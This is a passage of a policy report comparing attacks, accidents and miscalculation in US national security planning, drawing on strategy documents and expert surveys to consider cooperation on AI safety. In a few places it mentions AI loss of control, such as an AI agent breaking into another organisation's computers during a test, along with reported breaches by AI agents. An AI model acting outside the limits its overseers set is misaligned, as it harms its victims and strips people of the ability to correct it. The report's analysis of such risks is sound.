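# Conflict, Accident and Miscalculation in National Security Planning, and What the Emphasis Means for Cooperation on AI Safety

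## Attack, accident and miscalculation as different dangers

In national security planning, governments decide which dangers to prepare for and how much money, equipment and attention to give each one. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies do most of this work, and they have traditionally focused on what hostile states or groups can do, what they want and how to stop them. But wars and disasters also happen without anyone wanting them. Equipment fails, a crew misreads a radar screen, or a government moves troops in the mistaken belief that its neighbour will not mind. Throughout the Cold War, governments had to decide how to divide their effort between enemies and mishaps. The problem has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), because rival governments have to decide whether advanced AI is dangerous only in the other side's hands or also in their own.

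### The terms

An *attack* is harm that an adversary intends and carries out, such as Germany's bombardment of England with V-1 and V-2 missiles in 1944 and 1945. An *accident* is harm from a system or organisation failing in a way that nobody intended, such as when a corroded chemical tank leaks over a town. Someone can still be to blame for an accident. In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents but still blame Boeing for them.

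A *miscalculation* is a deliberate decision based on a false belief about the facts, the rival's intentions or the likely response. A government miscalculates when it seizes a disputed island because it wrongly expects the other claimant not to fight. *Inadvertent escalation* is a special case, in which a conflict grows because one side's deliberate act crosses a line it did not know the other side had drawn. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US Air Force, gives the Korean War as an example in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008). When United Nations forces drove into North Korea in late 1950, American officials considered and dismissed the possibility that China would enter the war. China had tried to signal its intention, but did so too subtly and did not realise that the Americans had missed the signal. Its entry brought two more years of fighting. Historians long assumed that the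 approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked China, but later work in Chinese records suggests that the line was the 38th parallel, much further south.

A *near miss* is an event that could have led to war or disaster but was stopped by a safeguard, a person or chance. The best-known candidate is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Stigler (2016) recounts that President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even".

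*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected losses exceed its expected gain, as when a state threatens nuclear retaliation against anyone who strikes it first. An attacker expects to succeed with probability *p*, to gain *G* if it succeeds and to suffer losses *L*, and it values leaving things as they are at *S*. It attacks if *pG* − *L* is greater than *S*. Threats of punishment raise *L*, strong defences lower *p* (which strategists call deterrence by denial), and rewards or reassurance raise *S*. All of these measures work by influencing a decision to attack. An accident caused by a corroding valve involves no such decision, which is why the former US navy secretary Richard Danzig argues that deterrence reduces attacks but not accidents. RAND makes a similar point about inadvertent escalation, in which leaders do not realise they are choosing whether to cross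 a line because they do not know it exists.

A *security dilemma* arises when steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe, and so provoke a response. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes a possible future example. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side keeping some weapons that would survive a first strike, often on submarines. If one state tried to protect itself by using AI to track its rival's submarines better, the rival might fear losing those weapons and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis.

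### Threat as capability plus intent

Security analysts usually understand a threat as capability plus intent. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010), a glossary for its own agencies, distinguishes an adversary, which may have the intent to do harm without the capability, from a threat, which has both.

A saboteur who opens the valve on a chlorine tank beside a town has both the means and the intent to do harm. If the valve corrodes instead, the gas can kill just as many people, but the release does not meet the definition because nobody intended it. DHS uses the word *hazard* for a source of harm that nobody directs at a target. An accidental hazard arises from negligence, error or unintended failure, and the department's example is a chemical storage tank in a loading area without a concrete barrier. Pandemics also fail the definition because they lack intent,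 and some writers call such dangers actorless threats.

Official usage is inconsistent, however. FEMA's *Definitions*, a page from the US emergency management agency, reproduces the same lexicon's main entry for "threat", which covers any natural or man-made occurrence with the potential to do harm. That includes a hurricane, which would not count as a threat under the capability-plus-intent test. An official who reports "no threat" may therefore mean only that no enemy is planning anything, or, more broadly, that nothing dangerous is likely to happen.

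The broader tool is a formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

For an attack, threat is the probability that somebody attempts it, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm that follows. The formula can also cover harms without an enemy. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) applies it to Hurricane Katrina, where the threat was the storm surge and the vulnerability was the chance that the levees and flood walls of New Orleans would fail under it. In some places the water rose above the height the engineers had designed for, and in others the walls collapsed at lower water levels because the soil beneath them was weaker than expected.

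In one example, DHS calculates the chance that an attack or a natural disaster will damage a facility. The chance of an attempted attack is 5 per cent. Guards fail to stop it 10 per cent of the time and security equipment fails 30 per cent of the time, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15 per cent. The chance of a natural disaster striking the facility is 20 per cent. The chance of damage from either source is therefore 1 − (0.8 × 0.9985), or 20.12 per cent. Removing the attacker would reduce this to 20 per cent, whereas halving the chance of the disaster would reduce it to about 10 per cent. The figures are made up for teaching and are not evidence about real facilities, but they show that a planner using the formula can find that the largest danger does not come from an enemy.

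The result depends on what the planner counts as a threat. *Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) analyses AI using the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. It describes threat as the actors, intentions and capabilities that create pathways to harm. A planner who takes this to cover only deliberate harm will enter zero as the threat from an accident, and the calculated risk will be zero however great the vulnerability or consequence.

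The Federation also warns against treating the formula as a literal equation, because its terms affect one another. For example, if a government fortifies one building, attackers may choose another target, date or method, which DHS calls threat shifting. A hurricane does not change course in response to a higher flood wall. Planners can reasonably treat enemies as a separate problem because they adapt, but that does not justify treating them as the larger problem.

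### One wreck, several explanations

Suppose a maritime patrol aircraft with eleven people on board vanishes from radar sixty kilometres off the coast of a rival state. The two governments have quarrelled about these flights for a year. The next morning a fishing boat picks up part of a wing, but the rest of the aircraft lies under two thousand metres of water.

| What happened | Category | What might have prevented it |
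|---|---|---|
| The coastal state's leaders ordered a missile crew to destroy what they knew to be a patrol aircraft | Attack | Deterrence |
| A fuel fault stopped the engines | Accident | Better maintenance |
| A missile crew launched a live missile during a drill | Accident | Locks and drill procedures |
| A missile crew fired on purpose, in the false belief that the aircraft was a bomber about to strike | Miscalculation | Better identification, or a radio call |
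| The aircraft flew a route that its commanders thought routine, through a zone that the coastal state had privately resolved to defend | Inadvertent escalation by the patrolling state | A public statement of where the zone lay |

In every case but the fuel fault, a missile brings the aircraft down. Divers who found missile fragments could rule out the fault, but they would learn nothing about what the crew believed when it fired. The categories describe decisions, so a single event can fall under several. In the last case, the patrolling state escalated without knowing it, and the coastal state then attacked on purpose.

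Even the governments concerned may not know the facts for days. A crew that fired by mistake has a motive to report that the aircraft was behaving aggressively, and a coastal government whose forces did not fire cannot easily prove it. Meanwhile, the patrolling government has to say something to the families and the press.

Now suppose the fuel fault was the true cause. The patrolling government knows that its rival has the capability, with missiles within range, and last month's threat against the flights looks like intent. It concludes that the rival shot the aircraft down, and sends warships to guard the search. The coastal government knows that it fired nothing, so it sees the accusation as a pretext and the warships as the start of an assault, and it moves its missiles out of their bases to protect them. The patrolling government sees the missiles moving in satellite pictures and takes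 this as confirmation. On the fourth day it bombs the missile units, believing that it is about to lose more aircraft, and the coastal state fires back.

The sequence begins with an accident, continues with a miscalculation on each side and ends in a war that both governments entered deliberately. If a salvage crew had recovered the engines on the third day, the episode might have been only a near miss. *Back to the Brink*, from the Dutch security institute HCSS, explains why such sequences are hard to stop. Once a crisis has begun, whatever the trigger, not losing becomes a goal in itself, even if the original stakes were small. RAND similarly objects to the image of an escalation ladder, because nobody climbs a ladder by accident, and prefers the image of people picking their way down a steep ravine.

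Threats would have helped in the first row of the table. In the four-day crisis they made the misunderstanding worse, because each government took the other's show of strength as proof of hostile intent. RAND argues that when a rival has misunderstood, a state should clarify its intentions before threatening it. The two remedies overlap when a state announces exactly what it will not tolerate, since this both corrects a misunderstanding and makes a threat. RAND cites the American warning to Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War.

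### Why the dangers do not stay apart

Rivalry makes accidents both more likely and more dangerous. When tensions rise, the patrolling state flies more sorties with tired crews and postpones maintenance, and the coastal state gives its missile crews less time to identify what they see.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in a calm month the chance of losing an aircraft to an accident is 1 per cent, and the chance that the rivals mistake the loss for an attack is also 1 per cent. The combined chance is 1 in 10,000. In a tense month, suppose the chance of an accident rises to 3 per cent and the chance of a mistake to 20 per cent. The combined chance is then 60 in 10,000, sixty times as high, although accidents are only three times as likely. A planner who averages each chance over the two months (2 per cent and 10.5 per cent) and multiplies the averages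 gets 21 in 10,000, but the true average is 30.5 in 10,000. Multiplying the averages is correct only when the two probabilities are independent, and here tension raises both.

AI may strengthen the link between these dangers. The Federation of American Scientists expects AI in sensors, weapons and decision-support systems to leave people less time to interpret events and deliberate, especially in a crisis. It adds that competition between states and between companies weakens the incentive to slow deployment or spend on reducing shared risks.

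Unplanned acts do not always make a crisis worse. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorisation. According to the essay *Deterrence and Perception*, this probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue, but such happy outcomes are uncommon.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Writers on AI draw similar distinctions. Much of the field had divided AI risks into misuse and accidents when Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third class, structural risk, in 2019. *Misuse risk* is the possibility that people use AI unethically or maliciously, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. *Accident risk* is the possibility that an AI system causes harm by behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. *Structural risk* arises when a technology changes the situation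 in which people make decisions, so that even competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to choose badly.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway system of 1914. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. But their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, this helped to cause the First World War and to widen it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural cases from misuse and accidents by asking whether different conduct by one agent would have made the harm much less likely. In a case of misuse or accident it would have, for example if a criminal had had different motives or an engineer had been more careful. In a structural case the risk would have stayed about the same, because somebody else in that position would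 have faced the same pressures.

Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like a plain accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They felt pressure at the time to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see the same pressure between states. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, as saying that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

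Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, takes this further and argues that economic and geopolitical competition can drive the early release of untested systems, which raises the risk of both accidents and misuse. The problem with this view is that the structural class starts to include the other two, and Kilian notes that some researchers already regard most AI risks as structural. It seems more useful to treat structure as a possible cause of attacks, accidents and miscalculations than as a separate class of danger.

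The two vocabularies correspond only roughly. Misuse includes attacks by lone criminals as well as by rival states. Structural risk covers the security dilemma and much of what produces miscalculation, but a war can have structural causes without anyone being mistaken. For example, a state may strike early because it correctly sees that its nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable.

Another danger from AI, *loss of control*, fits neither scheme well. It means that an AI system acts outside the limits set by the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot promptly correct. For example, an AI agent might break into another organisation's computers during a test. This resembles an accident because no person intends the harm. But the Federation of American Scientists points out that weak oversight could leave people facing a system that is itself a threat, and the victim of such an intrusion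 would at first see something much like an attack. A rival government that was the victim would be in the same position as the two governments arguing over the missing aircraft.

How governments respond in that position depends partly on what they have prepared for. It therefore matters how strongly defence and intelligence institutions prioritise conflict over accident and misjudgement in their planning, and whether the record of wars and near misses justifies that priority. The priority may also affect cooperation on AI safety. Rivals have a reason to share what they know about preventing accidents if both fear one, but to withhold it if they mainly fear each other.

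## How strongly planning documents and expert opinion favour conflict

US government documents that rank the dangers facing the country put hostile states and criminals first and mention accidents further down. In surveys, the professionals who help to write such documents also name hostile use as AI's greatest threat to national security. On nuclear weapons, however, the specialists among them worry more about error than about attack.

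### The National Security Strategy and the National Defense Strategy

The president sets out overall policy in the National Security Strategy, most recently in 2025. The Pentagon then turns that policy into military priorities in the National Defense Strategy, released on 23 January 2026. According to *Department of War Releases National Defense Strategy* (2026), President Trump has described the 2025 strategy as an updated Monroe Doctrine. The original 1823 doctrine warned European powers against interfering in the Americas, so the comparison puts rival powers at the centre of policy.

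*The 2026 National Defense Strategy* (Bartha, 2026) lists the Pentagon's four priorities in order. The first is to defend the US homeland, and the second is to deter China "through strength, not confrontation". The other two are to have allies carry more of the burden and to expand the American defence industry. All four concern enemies or the means of fighting them. The wording on China suggests some care to avoid provoking a war, but it doesn't cover what a ship's captain should do when a Chinese frigate cuts across the bow. Such guidance may appear in the text below the headings or in other documents.

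*The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Russia, Europe and climate change among the subjects that have gone out of the Pentagon's strategy, and hemispheric security and "warrior ethos" among those that have come in. The dropped subjects include Russia, a nuclear-armed rival, as well as climate change, a danger without an adversary, so the Pentagon has not simply replaced other dangers with enemies.

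The public text is also a limited guide to the Pentagon's plans. The law requires the Pentagon to give Congress a classified strategy, and the public sees only an unclassified summary, according to KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy*. Detailed plans for handling collisions or false alarms could exist without appearing in that summary. CSIS treats the document as a second statement of policy rather than a plan for implementing it, and compares its tone in places to a political rally.

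A published strategy is also a message to rivals and to Congress, and a government that wants to deter China has much more reason to advertise its strength than its fear of its own mistakes. A ranking of threats also doesn't show where the money goes. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), an expert at the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, argues that the strategy ranks threats by importance but still implies that the United States can deal with the greater and lesser ones at the same time.

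### The Annual Threat Assessment

The Annual Threat Assessment is better evidence, because the intelligence agencies write it to describe dangers rather than to announce a programme. The March 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) starts with threats to the homeland, covering drug trafficking, other organised crime and migration, then terrorism and foreign missiles. Later chapters cover AI and quantum computing, then military, space, cyber and unconventional weapons, and finally each region of the world. No chapter or section heading covers accidents, misjudgement or pandemics.

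The agencies start with drugs and migration, which are not attacks by an adversary intending harm. Synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 Americans in the year to September 2025, but the cartels supply them to make money, and most migrants are looking for work. Like terrorism and missiles, though, both topics involve people whom the government can try to stop. The emphasis is therefore on hostile or unlawful actors, which is broader than an emphasis on war. The agencies' foreword describes their role as giving early warning of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities", which matches the definition of a threat as capability plus intent.

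Dangers that nobody plans appear in passages scattered through the later chapters. The main ones are these:

| Subject | Danger the agencies describe | Remedy they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese patrols near the disputed Senkaku Islands | Accidents or miscalculation could lead to inadvertent escalation with Japan | None |
| The war in Ukraine | Russia and NATO could come into direct conflict, inadvertently or deliberately | A peace settlement |
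| India and Pakistan | Terrorists could set off a crisis that neither government wants | None, though the agencies credit American mediation in the last one |
| Safer and more capable US satellites | A security dilemma, in which competitors respond with new weapons and more aggressive strategies | None |
| Advances in biotechnology | Laboratories could release pathogens unintentionally | None |
| AI in defence and intelligence | Systems could act with too much autonomy | Human control, and careful engineering before wide deployment |

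The Senkaku warning is the last sentence of a section on Chinese pressure against Japan. The agencies attach no probability to it, but they forecast that the number of missiles able to strike the United States will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Counting missiles is easier than estimating the chance of a collision at sea, and officials dividing a budget may give more attention to a danger with a number attached.

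The agencies treat unplanned escalation as a serious danger, although it has no heading of its own. They write that the most dangerous threat from Russia is an "escalatory spiral" that leads to direct hostilities, including nuclear exchanges, and this could happen without either side planning it. The agencies also recognise that American defences can alarm a rival. They judge that Chinese officials probably fear the planned Golden Dome missile shield will make the United States more willing to use force in a crisis.

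The section on AI is mostly about competition. The agencies call China the most capable competitor and write that it aims to overtake the United States by 2030. They add that humans must keep control of AI systems, and that engineers should reduce the risks of military and intelligence uses before the systems are broadly deployed. The advice is sensible but general, since it doesn't set a test for systems to pass or assign the work to any agency.

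The order of topics only partly reflects the analysts' own judgement of what is most dangerous. Presenting the assessment to the Senate, Gabbard (2026), the director of national intelligence, explained that it followed an existing structure of priorities. The agencies also concentrate on the most direct and serious threats of the coming year, and this short horizon makes rare dangers of every kind seem less important. An accident with a 2 per cent chance of happening in any one year looks minor in an annual report, but it has about an 18 per cent chance of happening within a decade.

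Outside critics may push the agencies to focus more on enemies. The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's attention to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but criticised the agencies for hedging on current cyber operations and on the most likely course of a Taiwan crisis.

### The Pentagon's rules for AI

The Pentagon concluded in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Alignment means that an AI system does what its designers and users intend, so imperfect alignment could cause accidents and loss of control. Moving too slowly is presumably a risk because a rival might move faster. The Pentagon therefore considered the danger of accidents and ranked it below the danger of moving too slowly, which is clearer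 evidence of a preference than leaving accidents out of the strategy would have been.

An older Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, gives more weight to accidents. It requires testing to limit unintended engagements, in which a weapon strikes people or objects that its operators did not mean to attack. For example, an autonomous missile might mistake a fishing boat for a patrol boat, and trials with many kinds of boat in bad weather might prevent this. The directive shows why strategy documents alone are a poor guide to how much an institution cares about accidents. They set priorities among enemies and regions, while safeguards tend to appear in technical rules that few outsiders read.

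Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in a June 2026 memorandum the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite those rules, set out in Directive 3000.09, and to bring the most capable AI models to soldiers and intelligence analysts more quickly. The rewrite could tighten or loosen the testing requirement, but the order to speed up adoption makes loosening more likely.

Congress has moved the other way on nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. In their foreword to the survey report, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the think tank director Philip Reiner write that military algorithms fail where the data are dirtiest, the testing is weakest and the stakes are highest. This, they write, is part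 of the reason American policy keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

### The British risk register

The United Kingdom's National Risk Register shows that a government can assess malicious attacks alongside accidents and natural hazards. The register rates each by how likely a bad case is and how much harm it would do, so an official can compare a terrorist bombing with an industrial explosion and ask which justifies more spending.

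Estimates of two dangers can differ in reliability even when they are placed on the same scale. Engineers can estimate the chance of an accidental explosion partly from the record of earlier ones, whereas the chance of a bombing depends on people who adapt to the government's defences.

The register is also a tool for civil emergencies, not a military strategy. Its closest American counterparts are the Department of Homeland Security's risk assessments, which also cover both attacks and disasters. Its contrast with the National Defense Strategy therefore mostly reflects a difference between two kinds of institution, and does not show that Britain cares about accidents while the United States does not.

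### A survey of 111 national security professionals

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ran their survey for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and 111 people, just under a third, completed the questionnaire. It offered each of them $150. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents included retired generals, senior diplomats and intelligence leaders, and some academics and technologists.

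The answers depended heavily on the question. The table gives the leading answer to four ranking questions, in IST's paraphrase:

| Question | Who answered | Leading answer | Does the danger need an enemy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three threats from AI to US national security | Full sample | Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons (72%) | Yes |
| Top three concerns about AI in the military | Full sample | AI speeding up decisions beyond human command (62%) | No, though rivalry can make it worse |
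| Top three cybersecurity challenges from AI-driven threats | 42 people, mostly cyber experts | Attacks that come faster than defenders can respond (70%) | Yes |
| Top three AI risks to nuclear weapons systems | 42 people, mostly defence and weapons experts | Wrong or ambiguous AI recommendations, and over-reliance on AI under time pressure (62% each) | No |

Answers to the broadest question in IST's survey clearly support the premise. Only 39 per cent of respondents put people gradually ceding agency to AI systems among their top three threats, far fewer than chose adversarial misuse. But the question asked about "threats", a word that may have led respondents to think of an adversary first. IST did not vary the wording, so the survey cannot show how much difference it made. IST also listed the answers in the same order for everyone, which can favour those near the top.

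The nuclear specialists gave the clearest counter-example. In their written answers, most treated the main danger as unplanned nuclear use after an error, a misreading or a faulty early warning. One feared "the launch of a nuclear weapon from errant data". In the full sample, 96 per cent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 per cent agreed that AI should not autonomously control the systems that command them. Human control preserves political authority as well as guarding against accidents, so these majorities do not reflect fear of accidents alone.

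Loss of control worried the respondents too, although they disagreed widely about how likely it was. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent. The middle half of the estimates ran from 15 to 75 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports this result as 33 per cent of respondents expecting the event. A median of 33 per cent means that half the respondents put the chance at or below that figure, and it does not show how many thought the event more likely than not.

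The spread may partly reflect different ideas of what the question covered. One person might imagine an AI agent that breaks its limits for an afternoon, and another a permanent loss of human authority. Most respondents thought an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050 was much less likely than loss of control, and only 26 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Many therefore seem to think people would usually survive a loss of control and perhaps reverse it.

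IST highlighted another figure, that 61 per cent of respondents rated the risk of such a catastrophe at or above the level they would accept in return for American leadership in AI. But only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the figure represents about 34 people, or 31 per cent of the full sample. It includes some whose estimate and limit fell in the same range. Of the 56, 45 per cent gave an estimate clearly above their limit.

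Two-thirds of respondents were also concerned about the lack of international norms for military AI, the highest figure for any diplomatic risk on the list, and 61 per cent thought the United States should seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Yet respondents rated international coordination the least effective of the measures against catastrophic AI risk. Holding both views is reasonable if they think agreements would help but doubt that rivals will make or keep them. Fifty-four per cent expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely.

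The sample probably leans towards concern about AI. Ninety-three per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and IST warns that its method may attract people who consider AI an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey and was a project partner, campaigns on AI risk and hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its funders do not determine its conclusions, and it reports its methods in enough detail for readers to find the weaknesses.

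This lean may well have raised the estimates of loss of control, so those estimates should not be taken as the views of the whole profession. The ranking of adversarial misuse is harder to explain this way. If a group unusually interested in AI safety put enemies first, officials with less interest probably would too. IST closed the survey before that summer's breaches by AI agents became public, so the results cannot show whether the breaches changed anyone's mind.

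### AI experts and the American public

AI experts outside the security profession ranked the risks differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them over three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements that arise only because experts read a question differently.

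The experts rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Assuming that governments and companies add no further safeguards against AI risks, the experts gave the highest average severity, 3.49, to both dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Weapons and cyberattacks came third. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 per cent for competition.

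Saeri and colleagues define the weapons category as deliberate human use of AI to do harm. Dangerous capabilities, the top category, can cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so the result does not show that experts ranked accidents above attacks. It does show that experts often rate a category that requires no enemy at least as severe as one that does. The high ranking of competition also fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument that rivalry can push careful people into unsafe choices.

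The margins are small, and the 95 per cent intervals for catastrophic harm overlap, at 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 12.0 to 21.6 per cent for competition. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or the analysis. Tkeshelashvili is one of the study's many co-authors, so it is not entirely separate from the IST survey, although one person out of 272 cannot have changed the average much.

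*American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, presents a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with technological competition. In the poll, 87 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years, and 43 per cent thought it very likely. The charts include no matching question about a serious AI accident, so they do not show whether Americans expect attacks more than accidents.

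Gallup also asked Americans whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons. 39 per cent were in favour and 48 per cent against. When they were asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. A rival's weapons would not make American ones any less likely to malfunction, but for about one American in seven, the prospect of falling behind apparently outweighs any objection they had before. The Pentagon reasons the same way in its January strategy.

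### How far the premise holds

The premise that planning favours conflict is well supported as a description of what American institutions say publicly. The Pentagon ranks the homeland and China first, the intelligence agencies organise their threat assessment around actors who might do harm, and the AI strategy puts speed ahead of alignment. The premise needs qualifying, though, because the threat assessment ranks cartels and smugglers as high as rival states, and the agencies treat a spiral into war as the worst danger from Russia even though they don't give it its own heading.

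The professionals are less committed to this order than the institutions are. On the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 38 per cent of IST's respondents chose a balance, 32 per cent favoured safety and 29 per cent favoured speed, including only 2 per cent who strongly favoured it. These figures are rough because the sample was self-selected, but they differ greatly from the position the Pentagon took in January. If many officials privately share the respondents' views, the emphasis on conflict must come partly from how their institutions work, not only from what officials believe.

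Published rankings and opinion surveys cannot establish that defence and intelligence institutions spend most of their planning effort on deliberate acts by rivals, though this is plausible. The share of effort that goes to accidents would show up in budgets, staff numbers, testing programmes and the scenarios that commanders rehearse. An institution could run a large safety programme that its strategy never mentions.

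## Why defence institutions plan around adversaries

Defence ministries decide much of what to buy by imagining wars. A planner names a likely opponent, writes a scenario in which it attacks, works out what forces would defeat it and asks for the money to pay for them. Analysts call this threat-based planning, and it leaves little room for accidents because it starts with an opponent. Budgets, military doctrine, reporting habits, blame and the design of intelligence agencies all reinforce the focus on adversaries. It can make sense for some organisations to specialise in enemies while others deal with accidents, so this focus may not be a fault.

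### From a named opponent to a budget line

The Pentagon's Bottom-Up Review of 1993 shows how the method works. The Soviet Union had collapsed, so the Pentagon needed a new basis for deciding how large its forces should be. It chose two possible wars, one starting with an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and the other with a North Korean invasion of South Korea. Planners assumed that American forces would have to halt the invasion, build up their strength and counter-attack. They estimated that one such war would take four or five army divisions, ten air force fighter wings, about 100 heavy bombers and four or five aircraft carriers, along with marines and special forces. The two wars might break out at nearly the same time, so the Pentagon planned a force that could fight both. Each division and carrier then needed money for crews, fuel, spare parts and replacement equipment.

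Suppose an official had believed that war in Korea was most likely to start with a collision at sea that both governments misread. She could not have turned that risk into a number of divisions, because her scenario had no invading army to count. The remedies, such as better radio procedures and an agreed telephone line, cost little and need no extra forces, so even colleagues who agreed with her could have left the plan unchanged.

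The method can cover some tasks besides war. The same review found that ten carriers would be enough for the two wars, but kept twelve, one of them in reserve, mainly so that the navy could keep ships abroad in peacetime. Accident prevention is harder to include because, unlike patrols, it does not translate easily into a number of ships. In 2001 the Pentagon moved towards planning around capabilities. Planners still had to assume an adversary, but they asked how it might fight rather than who it might be.

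Defence institutions address accidents later, when engineers design each weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that a Pentagon safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest to an acceptable level. Engineers can use such a standard to stop a missile from launching during a drill. The standard is less helpful if the missile does launch and a rival mistakes it for an attack, because that danger depends on what two governments believe as well as on how the weapon works.

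### Why rivals attract money and safety costs it

In *Militarism*, Van Evera (2001) traces military budgets to officers' careers. A government lawyer can move to a private firm, but many officers have only one possible employer, apart from defence companies that depend on the same budget. Promotions are scarce and most officers have to retire in mid-life. A growing service creates more senior posts, which can save an officer's career. This gives officers a reason to emphasise problems that only armed force can solve. Van Evera thinks they want civilians to buy force rather than go to war, but to sell it they have to persuade civilians that they might need to use it.

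Van Evera cites a 1971 study by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, which found that the US military had asked for 25 to 35 per cent more than the president and Congress thought adequate in every year since the Second World War. This is weak evidence of exaggerated threats, since most departments ask for more than they expect to get. Disagreements between services about the same enemy are better evidence. In the late 1950s American officials argued about a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles that justified a bigger air force budget. Air force intelligence thought the gap was larger than army and navy intelligence did. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that there was no Soviet lead.

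Japan's services disagreed similarly between the world wars. The army favoured confrontation with the Soviet Union to the north, while the navy favoured a southern advance that risked war with the United States. Admiral Suetsugu Nobumasa said in 1934 that even war with the Americans was acceptable "if it will get us a budget".

Accident prevention competes poorly for defence budgets. It may save money over twenty years, but this year it takes up inspection hours, keeps ships in dock and delays deliveries. When there is a rival, the delay itself also looks dangerous, because the rival might use the time to get ahead. The Pentagon reasoned this way in January 2026, when it ranked the risk of moving too slowly on AI above the risk of imperfect alignment.

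Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI developers use a supposed arms race with China to justify abandoning established safety thresholds. They point out that the arms race with the Soviet Union did not have this effect. During that period, the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed formal risk analysis and recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West do not measure how much safety work the rivalry with China has displaced, but Starr's work does show that a country can set explicit safety limits during an arms race.

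More money might not change priorities either. The political scientist Zegart finds that American intelligence agencies failed to adapt to terrorism in the 1990s, when their budgets were shrinking, and are struggling to adapt to new technology now that their budgets are at a record high. She attributes the failures mainly to how the agencies work as organisations. Commanders could similarly keep ignoring a safety office after its budget grew.

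### Offensive plans before 1914

Armed forces also prefer plans that leave them in control. Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* compares two explanations of how states choose to fight, one based on the threats a state faces and the other on the needs of its military organisations. In the Niskanen Center's summary of his argument, militaries adopt doctrines to reduce uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether civilians will interfere. An army that attacks first can follow its own timetable instead of reacting to the enemy's.

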